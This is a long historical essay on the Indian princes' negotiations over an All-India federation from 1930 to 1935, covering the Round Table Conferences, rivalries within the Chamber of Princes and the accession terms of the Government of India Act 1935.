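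Both plans threatened Hyderabad because they would give British India a central government answerable to elected politicians, as Keyes had warned. Sir Akbar Hydari, the Nizam's finance minister, therefore drafted a federation without one. In a note of 2 October, he proposed to abolish the British Indian centre and replace it with a small assembly of 72 members. The provinces would send 36 and the states 24, and the Crown would nominate the other 12, so the states and the nominees together would have as many votes as the provinces. The assembly would handle matters of common concern, and the provinces would take the remaining British Indian subjects. The Crown would keep control of foreign affairs, relations with the states, defence, finance, and law and order.

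On the voyage to London Hydari showed this plan to Sir George Schuster, the Finance Member of the Viceroy's council. Schuster liked the idea of getting rid of "the popular demagogues" but told him that British Indian politicians would never agree to lose their platform at the centre. Hydari then added a British Indian centre to the plan, on condition that it had no influence over the federal assembly. The provinces would choose the assembly's British Indian members directly, whereas Haksar and Panikkar apparently wanted to draw theirs from the British Indian legislature. The difference mattered because Hydari wanted the federation to restrain popular government at the centre, while the Chamber's advisers were prepared to accept it there to keep both it and the British out of the states.

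### The offer in London

The states' delegation of sixteen was more representative than the Chamber. Hydari, Ismail and the Gaekwar of Baroda, whose states had refused to take part in the Chamber, sat alongside the members of the Standing Committee. The Maharaja of Rewa represented conservative rulers and the Chief of Sangli the smaller states, though Udaipur, Jaipur, Jodhpur and Indore had no delegate of their own. On 2 November the delegation agreed that the states should join British India in a federal structure for the joint control of matters of common concern. Supporters of all three schemes could accept this wording because it left open who would control the centre and how many matters counted as common.

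The conference opened on 12 November, and on 17 November the delegates began to debate whether India's constitution should be federal or unitary. Sapru, who led the Indian Liberals, spoke first. He appealed to the princes as Indians first and princes afterwards, and asked them whether they would join an all-India federation. Bikaner spoke next and answered favourably, in a speech that Sapru had helped him write.

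Bikaner said that federation had "no terrors" for the princes, but he attached many conditions, as recorded in the Government of India's *Indian Round Table Conference Proceedings* (1931). He said the states were already sovereign in their own right, while British India had only the authority that Britain devolved to it. Whether the states joined would depend on the structure of the new government and on constitutional and fiscal safeguards. They would adapt their own institutions in their own time, without outside interference. He wanted a supreme court with full powers to decide disputes over treaty rights, and he insisted that the states consent to the list of common subjects. Some princes, he added, also wanted a council to advise the Viceroy on the states. He said they would find it difficult to accept new ties while their existing rights depended on whatever the British thought expedient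 at the moment.

Other members of the Standing Committee pressed harder. Patiala, who, like Nawanagar, later turned against the scheme, asked on 19 November how the princes could federate before they knew what rights and duties they were bringing. He wanted the highest available court to settle this first. The next day Hamidullah, the Nawab of Bhopal, said a free Indian state meant "the disappearance of that doctrine of Paramountcy".

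These speeches support Ashton's view that the Standing Committee saw federation mainly as a way to gain autonomy in internal affairs, though he probably goes too far in calling this the only purpose. Since 1914 Bikaner had been asking for the states to be consulted before the legislature of British India decided anything that affected them, and a federation would have given them votes there. He may also have had personal hopes. Sir Reginald Glancy, a member of the Secretary of State's council, reported in 1931 that Bikaner was said to covet the defence portfolio in a federal ministry.

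### Why the other parties welcomed it

Sapru had come to London to demand a declaration in favour of Dominion Status. He needed the British Indian delegates to stand together, but the Muslims among them would not join without guarantees for their own position. According to the timeline in the University of Nottingham's *Round Table Conference*, the delegates almost reached a compromise on 16 November before the Muslims rejected it. Sapru had already begun to work on federation as the alternative. On 10 November he and Lord Reading, the former Viceroy who now spoke for the British Liberals on India, had agreed to put it first on the agenda.

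In public Sapru gave three reasons for wanting the states in the federation. They would make the constitution more stable, their entry would begin the unification of India at once, and they had practical experience of defence that British India lacked. At the end of November he wrote more bluntly to a colleague that "if we leave the States out, we shall get nothing". The British parties were not going to hand a unitary central government to elected Indians, but they might give a central government more power if princes sat in it.

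This was a fair reading of official opinion. Sir Malcolm Hailey, whom the government had brought to London as a constitutional adviser, wrote to Irwin on 14 November that the British could go further towards responsible government if the princes had strong representation in a federal assembly and the Viceroy could nominate many of its members. He admitted that the princes' proposal might be only "a good red herring", but thought that with luck it could prove worth pursuing. Either way, it was useful to the Conservatives and Liberals, who had feared before the conference that Indians would unite in demanding Dominion Status and could now talk about federation instead.

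Samuel Hoare, a Conservative delegate who became Secretary of State the following year, wrote in a memorandum of 12 December for his party's business committee that with a federal constitution Britain could "yield a semblance of responsible government" and keep the realities of control. Because Hoare was writing for fellow Conservatives and had no Indian audience to reassure, the memorandum is strong evidence of what he wanted from the princes, though he also had reason to make federation sound safe to sceptics in his party.

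Reading moved further than Hoare. On 11 November he told Ismail that he still opposed Dominion Status but would support federation. Nine days later he told the conference that Dominion Status was the natural outcome of the 1917 declaration, without saying how quickly it should come. He also described an all-India federation as the greatest the world had yet seen. On 5 January he committed the British Liberals to a central government responsible to the people, with safeguards.

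### What the delegates thought they had agreed

*Federating the Raj* (2019), an article on Hyderabad's place in these debates, calls federation a "capacious model" through which Indians imagined many political futures. Delegates at the conference agreed on it easily because it was so broad. Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Gidney, who represented the Anglo-Indian community, was one of the few to point out the difficulty. He supported federation, but said that on the terms reported in the press, the states' connection with British India would for some time be more sentimental than practical.

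The delegates disagreed first about how much a federal government should do. Patiala had said that the states would keep their autonomy except in matters of common concern. N.M. Joshi, who spoke for Indian workers, wanted federal labour laws enforced throughout India and hoped that the princes would agree. A sub-committee under Lord Sankey, the Lord Chancellor, began to work out the federal structure at the end of November. It recommended replacing the existing central legislature with one of two houses, both including members from the states. It also recommended that the federal authority should eventually take over income tax, civil and criminal law, and law and order, largely because Sapru and the Hindu Liberals insisted on this. Sapru wanted the centre to have these powers because responsibility at the centre would mean little if the centre had hardly anything to do. The Muslim delegates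 wanted to give the same subjects to the provinces because they expected Hindus to dominate the centre.

Hydari had similar objections. He had left India with a plan for a small assembly and a short list of subjects, but now faced a much closer union with British India than he had intended. By August 1931 the Nizam was making his entry conditional on a written assurance that the Crown would have the "moral and material means" to protect Hyderabad under its treaties.

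The conference's procedure allowed these differences to stand. According to the Government of India's introduction to the proceedings, the delegates did not intend the opening debate to reach conclusions, and MacDonald, the Prime Minister and chairman, ruled that they would "note" the sub-committees' reports without passing them as decisions. Sankey's sub-committee had the supreme court, which Bikaner had strongly stressed, on its agenda but ran out of time to examine it. When the conference closed on 19 January 1931, the delegates had committed themselves to federation with safeguards but had not settled the size of the two houses, the method of election or the representation of religious communities. In their final resolution, they claimed a "substantial measure of agreement on the main ground-plan".

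Paramountcy remained unsettled too. Thompson (1930), in *The Round Table Conference*, a column for The Spectator of 6 December, wrote that little had emerged except that a unitary government was unpopular and that the princes wanted paramountcy to end. On 3 December Bikaner had warned MacDonald in private that the princes could not federate until they knew where they stood on it. He repeated the complaint on 9 January, with support from Alwar and Patiala, and asked for an eminent British lawyer to reinforce the Political Department, whose prejudice he compared to a stone wall. Not even all the princes in London agreed with him. Rewa privately dissociated himself from the Standing Committee because he wanted an unrestricted paramountcy to protect the states from agitation in British India.

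Irwin had doubted from the start that the princes realised what they were doing. On 8 December he telegraphed that they would have no need for federation if the British gave them what they asked, by promising never to transfer the states to an Indian government and also making large concessions on paramountcy. In a note of 5 January Watson, his Political Secretary, used the same logic to argue for putting pressure on the princes. He suggested that the British might have to abandon non-interference and force the rulers to improve their subjects' conditions. The more firmly the British exercised paramountcy over the states, he reasoned, the readier the rulers would be to accept an effective federation as a way out.

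## How the princes' common position broke up, 1931 to 1935

When the Standing Committee's members returned from London in early 1931, they asked Irwin to postpone the talks on paramountcy that he had promised them. They thought there was too little time before he was to leave India in April. Ashton believes the main reason was a quarrel among the committee's leaders, which would have made it hard for them to present a single case.

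### The contest for the Chancellorship

Patiala and Bikaner had worked together for ten years, but they disliked each other, and Patiala resented Bikaner's reputation as the abler statesman. In March 1931 Bikaner backed the Nawab of Bhopal for Chancellor, and Bhopal narrowly defeated Patiala.

Patiala responded by attacking the federal scheme that the other two had supported in London. In a pamphlet of 15 June he called federation a "radical innovation" that would subvert the states' institutions. He wanted to enlarge the Chamber into a "Union of States", whose Standing Committee would confer with a similar committee of the British Indian legislature on matters of common concern. The Spectator found this hard to reconcile with Patiala's enthusiasm for federation the year before, and thought the plan might please the smaller states, "whose aspirations it flatters". Patiala had already raised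 doubts in London, so his objections probably did not come from losing the election, though the loss gave him a reason to campaign on them.

Bikaner replied in public, and at first the largest states continued to support federation. On 22 June the Star (Christchurch) (1931) reported that the rulers of Hyderabad, Mysore, Travancore, Kashmir, Gwalior, Jaipur, Baroda and Jodhpur generally approved of it. Those eight states had 40.4 million people, half the princely states' population. Another writer in The Spectator (1931) thought most of the other rulers accepted the principle and objected only to the method. When the princes met in Bombay in July, they rejected Patiala's scheme, and he partly withdrew his opposition. But many smaller states still distrusted federation, according to The Spectator, and Patiala now looked to them for support.

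### The confederation scheme

In August 1931 Patiala and his cousin, the Maharaj Rana of Dholpur, produced a second plan, under which the states would enter the federation as one bloc. The idea came from Sir Prabhashankar Pattani, regent of the Kathiawar state of Bhavnagar, who had recommended it at the first London conference. Pattani argued that the states, "standing together as a collective body", could make British India take account of their strength. He thought each would be "swallowed up" if they federated one by one.

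Dholpur took the confederation scheme to the second session of the conference, held in London from September to December. Under the scheme, as set out in the proceedings of the Indian Round Table Conference (1932), an electoral college of all the federated states would choose the states' members of the federal legislature. Patiala and Dholpur wanted to form this college by enlarging the Chamber. The scheme's supporters preferred a single house, with half the seats for the states. If there had to be two, the states would hold half the seats in the upper house and a share of the lower house in proportion to their population. The confederation would have no executive and no sovereignty of its own. Patiala and Dholpur also wanted to limit responsible government at the centre to matters that strictly concerned both the states and British India.

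The smaller states liked the confederation scheme because they could not expect seats of their own in the federal upper house. The conference's committee on the federal structure recommended a house of 200 members, 80 of them from the states. That was too few for all 108 rulers who sat in the Chamber in their own right, and most other states would at best have shared a member with their neighbours. Under the confederation scheme, each state would help choose all the states' members. The Chief of Sangli and the Raja of Sarila, who spoke for the smaller states, supported it. Dholpur warned the conference that without the scheme, many rulers who had approved of federation would withdraw when they found they could not have a seat.

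The two sponsors, Patiala and Dholpur, also had their own reasons. Patiala hoped that the smaller states would help him regain the Chancellorship. Sir Reginald Glancy reported that Dholpur, whose state bordered the British district of Agra, stood in "great dread" of democratic propaganda from there. Their campaign infuriated Bikaner and Bhopal, because the smaller states were now demanding individual seats in an enlarged Chamber. In July Bikaner warned them in a circular letter that if they persisted, the larger states would have to claim several votes each, both in the Chamber and in the federal legislature.

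Hyderabad, Mysore, Baroda and Travancore would not accept an electoral college. They had stayed out of the Chamber in 1921, and the scheme would have let them into the legislature only through a larger version of it. Dholpur tried to reassure them by offering the greatest states permanent seats in proportion to their importance. If a state with four such seats nominated exactly four people, the college would have to adopt all of them. This would have protected Hyderabad's choice of members, but Hyderabad could expect to choose them anyway if it joined separately. The Nizam also rejected the Chamber princes' views on paramountcy, even though the plan's narrow range of common subjects was close to what Hydari had wanted in 1930.

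The Maharaja of Rewa shared Dholpur's fear of agitation. His state lay less than a hundred miles from Allahabad, and in 1930 some of his nobles had asked the Congress leader Jawaharlal Nehru to mediate a dispute. But he resented the Chamber's leaders for claiming to speak for everyone, and would not let them choose his representatives.

Pattani was right that a small state would be weak if it joined alone, but the electoral college would not necessarily have given the states a united voice. Sapru objected that the scheme would set a bloc of states against a British Indian bloc. Dholpur replied that the states did not mean to vote as a bloc, and that he expected them to side with neighbouring provinces in their own regions. If so, British India would seldom have faced the united strength that Pattani wanted. A ruler outvoted in the college would also have lost influence to the other princes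 instead of to British India, which was no better from the Nizam's point of view. Keeping the range of federal subjects narrow would have done more to prevent a state from being absorbed, and the princes could have demanded that without a college.

Pattani's argument was stronger for the period before the states joined, when the British still needed their consent. But Dholpur described the confederation as machinery for arranging representation, so it would have done little to help the princes negotiate together. The conference asked the princes to divide the states' seats among themselves by the end of March 1932. If they failed, the British government would set up an impartial tribunal to advise on the division. They had not agreed by the end of that year.

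### Nawanagar's customs dispute

The princes were also losing confidence in the British. In March 1931 Irwin had agreed a truce with Mohandas Gandhi, the Congress leader, who suspended civil disobedience. In August Bhopal complained to Lord Willingdon, the new Viceroy, that agitation was winning British India powers it had never had, while the princes could not even get the British to confirm their treaty rights. Samuel Hoare, the new Secretary of State, found that the princes spoke as if the British were certain to leave within five years. To reassure them, he suggested sending one of their disputes with the Government of India to arbitration. Ashton thinks Hoare obviously meant Nawanagar's dispute.

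The ruler of Nawanagar, the Jam Sahib, had a port at Bedi Bandar on the Kathiawar coast. In 1917 the Government of India stopped operating the Viramgam Line, a customs barrier between Kathiawar and British India, and for ten years the Jam Sahib kept the duty even on goods bound for British India. He extended the port, and his customs receipts rose from 10.49 lakhs of rupees in 1922-23 to 78.90 lakhs, or about £590,000, in 1926-27. In 1927 the government restored the barrier and allowed him to keep only 2 lakhs a year of the duty on those goods. He protested that the government had promised in 1917 not to hinder the port. Officials answered that the promise was conditional and that they could reconsider it if any Kathiawar state drew more seaborne trade than the British Indian ports.

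The Government of India was thus interpreting its own promise in a case where it stood to gain the revenue. The experience made the Jam Sahib the keenest advocate of arbitration among the princes. At the end of 1931 the government gave him a court of arbitration under Lord Dunedin, a British judge. Hoare had expected such a gesture to have an effect "out of all proportion" to the size of the dispute. But in February 1932 the Jam Sahib denounced federation as dangerous to the states and asked instead for the Simon Commission's consultative Council of Greater India. About fifty Kathiawar princes, meeting at Rajkot, supported him.

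The concession may have failed because one arbitration did not give him a right to another. He also had money at stake in the federation, since Nawanagar kept 44 lakhs a year in customs receipts, the largest share of the just over 182 lakhs that the states kept in 1932. That July, a British committee on the states' finances reported that such privileges would be "hard to reconcile with the ideal of a true Federation", and Hoare's cabinet committee on India thought it might have to exclude the states that had them.

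Rushbrook Williams, now the Jam Sahib's legal adviser, gave a different reason for the vote at Rajkot. He said that many smaller states had only just realised that Bikaner and Bhopal were committing them to arrangements without consulting them, and that they feared federation would extinguish them.

### The resolution of April 1932

Bikaner and Bhopal now had to compromise with their critics. In March 1932 the princes agreed that a committee of their ministers should try to reconcile the rival schemes. Bikaner and Patiala also agreed that they, Bhopal and Dholpur would not stand for Chancellor that year. This truce allowed the Jam Sahib, by then the most determined opponent of federation, to become Chancellor.

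Hoare was alarmed, because the general election of October 1931 had produced an overwhelming Conservative majority whose MPs would accept changes to India's central government only through a federation with a strong princely element. In a letter of 3 March he told Lord Lothian, who was in India chairing a committee on the franchise, that the princes must on no account vote against federation. If they did, he expected nine out of ten members of the Commons to go straight back to the Simon Commission's report. Copland (1997), in *A vision splendid*, rejects the view that federation was doomed from the start, and calls this perhaps the only time the princes could shape their own destiny. The letter supports Copland, since Hoare evidently believed that a collective refusal could wreck the reforms.

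Sir John Davidson, a British politician in India as chairman of the finance committee, and his colleague Lord Hastings intervened. On the evening of 30 March Davidson wrote to the Jam Sahib and Bikaner, timing the letters to arrive the next afternoon, while the Standing Committee was discussing its resolution on federation. He warned Bikaner that nothing could be more disastrous than to make the princes' friends in England think the princes were delaying or would never agree. Davidson did not tell Willingdon, whom he blamed for much of the difficulty with the states. Hastings admitted to Hoare that their intervention had been a "really rather dreadful intrusion".

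On 1 April the Chamber resolved that the states would join an all-India federation if the Crown guaranteed that:

- the constitution would contain the necessary safeguards
- the states' rights under treaties, sanads and engagements would remain "inviolate and inviolable"
- their sovereignty and internal independence would remain intact, and the Crown's obligations to them would not change

Ashton attributes the resolution to Davidson's warning. The Chamber avoided a refusal by leaving its disagreements unsettled. Bikaner could call the resolution an acceptance, while the Jam Sahib could say that no real federation would meet the third condition, because any ruler who joined would have to give up some powers.

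Willingdon concluded that the princes now regarded federation as inevitable. Hoare's advisers were less confident because of a formula that Bhopal had put to the Viceroy on 10 March. It proposed that an impartial tribunal make a final decision if a state claimed that a policy broke its treaty rights and negotiation failed. Combined with the second condition, the formula could oblige the Crown to protect the states even against the federal government they had joined. Ashton explains the formula as a concession that Bikaner and Bhopal made to secure peace in the Standing Committee. These two mainly wanted protection against the British, whereas the Jam Sahib wanted it against both the British and the federation.

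### Hyderabad and Rewa at Simla

Hoare told Willingdon, the Viceroy, to hold a more representative conference and to inform the princes that the Crown would not protect them in matters they had handed to the federation. A Federal Court would decide disputes over these matters, with an appeal to the Privy Council.

In August, before the discussion began, the Jam Sahib tried to stop it by writing to Hoare that the Standing Committee would not continue negotiating about federation until the British settled paramountcy to its satisfaction. The cabinet committee called this "nothing short of a concerted attempt to blackmail" the government. But he had not consulted Bikaner, Bhopal or Patiala. They announced that they would still discuss the scheme, though they would not join without a settlement on paramountcy. This weakened his threat, because a boycott needed their support.

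Representatives of twenty-five states met Willingdon at Simla from 20 to 22 September 1932. The Jam Sahib stayed away, and the others unanimously accepted the Federal Court. Bikaner and Bhopal then renewed the old demand for tribunals with binding powers to hear states' claims that the British had infringed their treaty rights outside the federal field.

Hydari and the Maharaja of Rewa strongly opposed Bikaner and Bhopal. They argued that it would be suicidal for the princes to weaken the Crown's power to protect them just when politicians in British India were openly challenging autocracy. Willingdon added that the British government would probably never let an outside body overrule the Crown. Bikaner and Bhopal had to accept a weaker formula, under which the British would have to send a tribunal any dispute that a court could decide, but would not have to follow its advice.

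Bikaner and Bhopal lost because they and their opponents feared different things. Outside the federal field, Bikaner and Bhopal mainly feared the Political Department, whose officials a court could restrain. Hydari and Rewa were more afraid of British India and wanted the Crown to be free to protect them as it saw fit. The two aims may have been less opposed than they seemed, since a binding decision on a customs duty need not have stopped the Crown from sending troops to help a ruler. But no one at Simla found a formula that both sides would accept.

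Hyderabad's attitude surprised the Standing Committee. The Nizam had himself asked for arbitration over Berar in the 1920s, and the committee's members had assumed he would be the first to want limits on paramountcy. Haksar wrote to Sapru in October that the Nizam's sole concern was to keep his state from "being swallowed up" by British India. Pattani had used the same words for this danger, but he had wanted the princes to meet it by combining, while the Nizam relied on the British. The Nizam was also demanding more from the British. Besides a written guarantee of protection, he now wanted them to separate Berar from the Central Provinces, because agitators there could use it as a base against Hyderabad.

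Willingdon noticed that many princes resented the Standing Committee as "a very close corporation" under Bikaner, Bhopal and Patiala. In Ashton's view, the Simla conference ended the near monopoly of influence that the committee's leaders had held for a decade.

### The upper house and the walkouts of 1933

The third session of the London conference opened on 17 November 1932 with only one prince present, the Raja of Sarila. Patiala had nearly bankrupted his state by his extravagance and had to stay in India. To protect his reputation, he persuaded Bikaner and Bhopal to stay too. The princes sent ministers instead, and Hoare's first impression was that these ministers had "explicit instructions not to commit their rulers too far".

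The ministers could not agree on the upper house. Those from the larger states wanted fewer than 200 members, with the states' seats divided by importance and population. Those from the medium-sized states wanted more than 250, so that each of the 108 rulers with his own place in the Chamber could have a seat in the legislature. If the states held 40 per cent of the seats, as the committee had recommended in 1931, they would have had 80 in a house of 200 and would have needed a house of 270 to get 108. Even then, states whose rulers did not have their own place in the Chamber would have had no seats. Hyderabad would have had less weight in a house where dozens of much smaller states each had a seat. The conference ended in December without a settlement, and Parliament eventually gave the states 104 seats out of 260.

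Money divided the states further. Mysore paid about a third of the 74 lakhs a year that the British collected from the states in tribute. Willingdon reported that Ismail had virtually "put a pistol at our heads" by refusing to federate unless the British cancelled Mysore's payment in full. The coastal states wanted to keep their customs revenue. The British could settle each demand separately, and a ruler had little reason to hold out for another state's demand.

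In March 1933 the British government published its proposals in a White Paper. A week earlier Willingdon had tried to explain them to some fifty princes and ministers in Delhi, but he found the princes so divided by personal jealousies that he regretted having tried. The Chamber met later that month. According to *India's Princes*, a press cable of 27 March, the Chamber again made entry into the federation conditional on safeguards for the princes' rights, and Bikaner urged his colleagues not to reject federation.

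Bhopal, Kashmir, Kolhapur and Travancore then gave notice that they intended to leave the Chamber. Bhopal had been its Chancellor only a year before. Patiala regained the office, but the Jam Sahib died in April, and apart from Bikaner few members of the new Standing Committee had much influence.

Willingdon took comfort from the defections because they showed that the Chamber was "moribund" as a representative body. Hoare did not, because he wanted an assurance that the princes would join, and the Chamber could no longer give one on their behalf. Willingdon told him that none of the princes would commit themselves until the bill became law and they knew exactly what their position would be, which Willingdon thought reasonable.

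### Patiala and the Diehards

The bill took two more years to pass, largely because of the Diehards, the Conservatives who opposed self-government for India. Winston Churchill, the best known of them, had left the party's shadow cabinet in January 1931 over its support for the reforms. *The princes and the Diehards* (Copland 1997) adds that Churchill wanted to replace Stanley Baldwin as leader. Most Conservative MPs would accept reform of the central government only if the princes took part, so a public refusal by the princes would have been the Diehards' best means of stopping the bill. On 8 February 1934 the newspaper editor H.A. Gwynne urged the Maharaja of Dewas Junior, a state in central India, to "stand firm and reject publicly and emphatically the Federal Scheme".

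The Diehards also accused the government of forcing the princes to join the federation. In March 1933 Willingdon had instructed political officers to explain the dangers of staying out. Colonel Wilberforce-Bell, the senior officer for the Deccan states, went further and told his princes that people would call them reactionary if they caused the scheme to fail. The government reprimanded him, but two visiting Conservative MPs had learned what he said, and the Diehards used his remarks as evidence of undue pressure.

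Patiala encouraged the Diehards. On 7 April 1934, the rulers of Patiala, Dholpur, Panna, Jhalawar and Bahawalpur wrote to the Conservative MP Major John Courtauld about the Chamber's attitude to federation (Bhupinder Singh, Udaibhan and colleagues, 1934). A copy of the letter is among Churchill's papers. Willingdon suspected that Patiala expected to receive whatever honours he asked for if he opposed the reforms. Ashton agrees that Patiala was vain enough for this, but thinks that by 1935 the attitude of Congress had given him a stronger motive.

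Congress had so far avoided a quarrel with the princes. At the London conference of 1931 Gandhi asked them to let their subjects elect the states' members of the federal legislature and to guarantee those subjects basic rights, but he did not press them when they refused. In June 1934 leaders of the All-India States' People's Conference, an organisation of the states' subjects, protested to him about this. Rajendra Prasad, the president of Congress, responded later that year by publicly condemning the princes' power to nominate members and the lack of guaranteed rights. Patiala had particular reason to worry about Prasad's speech, because the organisation had published an indictment of his rule in 1930. In January 1935 Patiala told the Chamber that democracy was a "discredited political theory" which British India should not try to impose on the states.

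In February princes and ministers met in Bombay to consider the bill and a draft Instrument of Accession, the document by which a ruler would join the federation and list the subjects he gave up to it. They declared both unacceptable without fundamental changes. Patiala sent the news to Churchill through Madhava Rao of the *Morning Post*, a London newspaper, before the India Office had official confirmation. On 26 February Churchill told an astonished House of Commons that the princes had rejected federation outright. Hoare had to publish another White Paper setting out the princes' objections and the changes the government would make. *Indian Princes*, a press cable of that week, reported newspaper stories that Hoare had spent much of a day on the telephone to Patiala and was preparing to abandon the scheme, which he had to deny.

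Churchill had exaggerated. The princes in Bombay had asked for changes and left themselves free to accept an amended bill. On 10 March Patiala, Bikaner and Bhopal together handed Willingdon a long memorandum asking for the changes, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Reforms in India* (1935). The three leaders who had fallen out over the Chancellorship in 1931 therefore still agreed on what they disliked in the bill. None of them had committed himself to join the federation when Parliament passed the bill in August.

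## The terms for joining the federation under the 1935 Act

The Government of India Act of August 1935 gave the eleven provinces of British India largely self-governing ministries and provided for a federation of the provinces and the princely states. The British could introduce provincial self-government whatever the princes decided, and did so in 1937, but the federation could not begin until enough rulers had agreed to join.

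Sections 5 and 6 of the Act, reproduced in vLex's *Government of India Act 1935* (1935), set the conditions. The King could proclaim the federation once both Houses of Parliament had asked him to and the states that had joined were together large enough to meet the accession threshold. The provinces would then enter automatically, but each ruler could choose whether his own state joined. Neither section mentions the Chamber of Princes.

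### The Instrument of Accession

A state joined when the King accepted an Instrument of Accession from its ruler, who signed for himself, his heirs and his successors. He had to sign in person, so a regent could not bring in a state whose ruler was still a child. In the Instrument he named the subjects on which the federal legislature could make laws for his state, and he could set limits on that power and on the authority of federal officials in his territory.

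Ashton describes the choice that a ruler had for each subject on the federal list:

- He could leave the subject out, and the federation would have no power over it in his state.
- He could accept the subject without limitations, and the federation could then make whatever laws it liked on it.
- He could accept the subject with limitations, and the federation could then make laws only on the conditions he had set.

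A ruler could, for example, accept federal excise duties on condition that his state kept the money. The British eventually agreed to this for the duties on matches and sugar.

The ruler could not choose freely from the list. The King could refuse any Instrument, and had to refuse one whose terms were inconsistent with the federal scheme. By September 1935 officials in Delhi were also planning to tell the princes that they had to accept a minimum number of subjects. But section 6 set no maximum number of limitations, so each ruler had to negotiate with the British to find out how many they would accept.

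Sir Walter Monckton, the Nizam's new legal adviser, observed in October 1935 that few princes recognised that federation meant any loss of sovereignty. Ranbir Singh, a judge in Dholpur who dedicated *The Indian States Under the Government of India Act, 1935* to its ruler, had no reason to exaggerate the loss, and he too concluded that a state would have to surrender its sovereignty over the federal subjects. According to Singh, the Secretary of State replied to one objection from the states that the government had never contemplated a federation in which they and British India would "do no more than act in concert on matters of common concern". The princes had wanted the Instruments to be treaties, which would oblige the Crown to safeguard their position in return for what they gave up, but section 6 places obligations only on the ruler.

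Section 6 has no provision for leaving the federation. A ruler could make his accession lapse if the federation was not established by a date he named. Once it was established, he could vary his Instrument of Accession only to give the federation more power. Parliament could amend certain listed provisions of the Act without affecting his membership, though no amendment could widen federal power over his state unless he agreed. This may imply that an amendment to some other provision would have released him, but the section does not settle the point, and Parliament would first have had to pass such an amendment.

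A ruler who stayed out could still join later. For twenty years the Governor-General could forward his request to the King without consulting the federal legislature; after that, both houses had to support it. Until he joined, his state's seats in the legislature would be empty, and as long as a tenth of the states' seats in a house were vacant, the members for the states that had joined could choose people to fill up to half of the vacancies. A ruler could end this disadvantage whenever he liked by joining, but he could not undo his accession, so a cautious ruler had good reason to let others join first.

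### The Federal Court and the reserve powers

Section 128 of the *Government of India Act 1935* (1935) required a ruler who had joined to use his own authority without impeding federal authority under the laws that applied in his state. The Governor-General could step in if he thought the ruler had failed to do so. The limitations in the ruler's Instrument were legally enforceable. If the federal government broke one, the ruler could appeal to the Federal Court, which the princes had accepted at Simla in 1932.

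The states' other rights did not have this protection. Ashton gives as examples the customs rights of the coastal states and the guarantees of defence that Hyderabad wanted from Britain. These lay outside the federal field, and British officials thought it unnecessary to list them in the Instruments. Under section 285 of the *Government of India Act 1935*, the Crown's rights and obligations towards the states stayed the same unless an Instrument changed them. The treaties therefore survived but remained difficult to enforce. Singh points out that no court in Britain or British India could judge how the British acted towards a state as the paramount power. The British had also made clear at Simla that they would not let a tribunal overrule the Crown.

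Rulers would have had to rely on the Governor-General to protect rights that their Instruments did not cover. Section 12 of the *Government of India Act 1935* gave him a special responsibility to protect the rights of the states and the rights and dignity of their rulers, and he could use his reserve powers for this on his own judgement. Suppose that Nawanagar's ruler had joined but kept customs out of his Instrument, and that the federal government had then tightened the customs barrier between his port and British India, as the Government of India had done in 1927. With no limitation on customs to cite in the Federal Court, he would have had to persuade the Governor-General to overrule the federal ministers, whose co-operation the Governor-General might have needed on other matters. The princes later asked for a schedule of such rights in each Instrument so that the court could protect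 them.

Section 2 met one of the princes' oldest demands by allowing only the King, or a Representative acting for him, to exercise the Crown's powers over the states, so elected Indian ministers would not inherit paramountcy. The Indian States Committee had recommended this in 1929. But the same man could be both the King's Representative and the Governor-General, and the provisions on the Crown's powers put no limits on paramountcy itself. A state that joined would therefore answer to the federation on some subjects and to the Crown on the rest. Bikaner and Bhopal had hoped that federation would reduce British control over their internal affairs, but they gained very little on this point.

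### Seats in the federal legislature

The princes did much better in the distribution of seats.

| | Upper house (Council of State) | Lower house (Federal Assembly) |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for British India | 156 | 250 |
| Seats for the states | 104 | 125 |
| Total | 260 | 375 |
| States' share of seats | 40 per cent | 33 per cent |
| States' seats if in proportion to population | about 58 | about 83 |

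The last row follows from Ashton's estimate that two-ninths of India's people lived in the states.

Under the rules in *Representatives of Indian States*, the second part of the Act's First Schedule, the rulers also chose the states' members and were not required to consult their subjects. A ruler with his own upper-house seat normally appointed someone to it for nine years. Rulers who shared an upper-house seat took turns filling it for a year at a time, or agreed on a joint appointment for three years. Rulers who shared a lower-house seat usually had one vote each and drew lots if they tied.

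British India's members, by contrast, were mostly to be elected. Under the first part of the schedule in the *Government of India Act 1935*, voters would elect most of British India's upper-house members, and the Governor-General would choose six. Members of the provincial legislatures would elect most of the lower house, voting separately for general, Muslim and Sikh seats.

Congress and the All-India States' People's Conference both wanted the states' subjects to elect these members, but they disagreed about how hard to press for it. Before the 1931 conference, the Congress Working Committee advised Gandhi that if the princes refused, he should suggest postponing the question of the states and discussing only British India's future. N.C. Kelkar, a leader of the States' People's Conference, wrote to Gandhi in June 1934 that if he was prepared to accept a constitution without elected members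 and guaranteed rights, he had done "a grave wrong to the States people".

Congress also objected to the Viceroy's reserve powers. In *A Constitutional History of India 1600-1935*, Keith (1936), a constitutional lawyer at Edinburgh, linked the two objections. He argued that the federal government offered only the semblance of responsible government, because the Governor-General would control defence and foreign affairs and the rulers' share of the legislature ruled out even the beginnings of democratic control. Hoare had used the word "semblance" himself, in private, in 1930. Keith was not a partisan of Congress, and he believed that true responsible government was possible in the provinces.

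The distribution of seats supports Keith's argument about the rulers. If all the states had joined, a party with no support among the rulers' members would have needed 188 of British India's 250 seats, or three in four, for a majority in the lower house. Only 105 of those 250 were general seats, and 82 were for Muslims. In the upper house, the party would have needed 131 of British India's 156 seats. Such majorities would have been very unlikely even if the rulers' members had not voted together.

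The distribution of seats among the states was a compromise that favoured the smaller ones in the upper house. Hyderabad had 18 per cent of the states' people but only 5 of their 104 seats there, or one for every 2.9 million people. Sikkim, with fewer than 110,000 people, had a seat of its own. In the lower house, where seats followed population more closely, Hyderabad had 16. The medium-sized states had asked for 108 separate seats in the upper house, but only 44 states got seats of their own.

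### The accession threshold

The federation could not begin until the states that had joined accounted for at least 52 of the states' 104 upper-house seats and at least half of the states' total population. The schedule fixed that total population at 78,981,912, so half was 39,490,956. A shared seat counted towards the 52 if at least half the states in the group had joined, and special rules covered the smallest states.

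Ashton calls the first version of this rule, from November 1932, a compromise between the large and the medium-sized states. Each side could in theory block the federation, because the large states had most of the people and the rest had most of the seats. Using the figures in the schedule, one can work out the smallest group of states that could have blocked it under each test.

| Test | Needed to start | Needed to block | Fewest rulers who could block |
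|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-house seats | 52 | 53 | 28 |
| Population | 39,490,956 | 39,490,957 | 8 |

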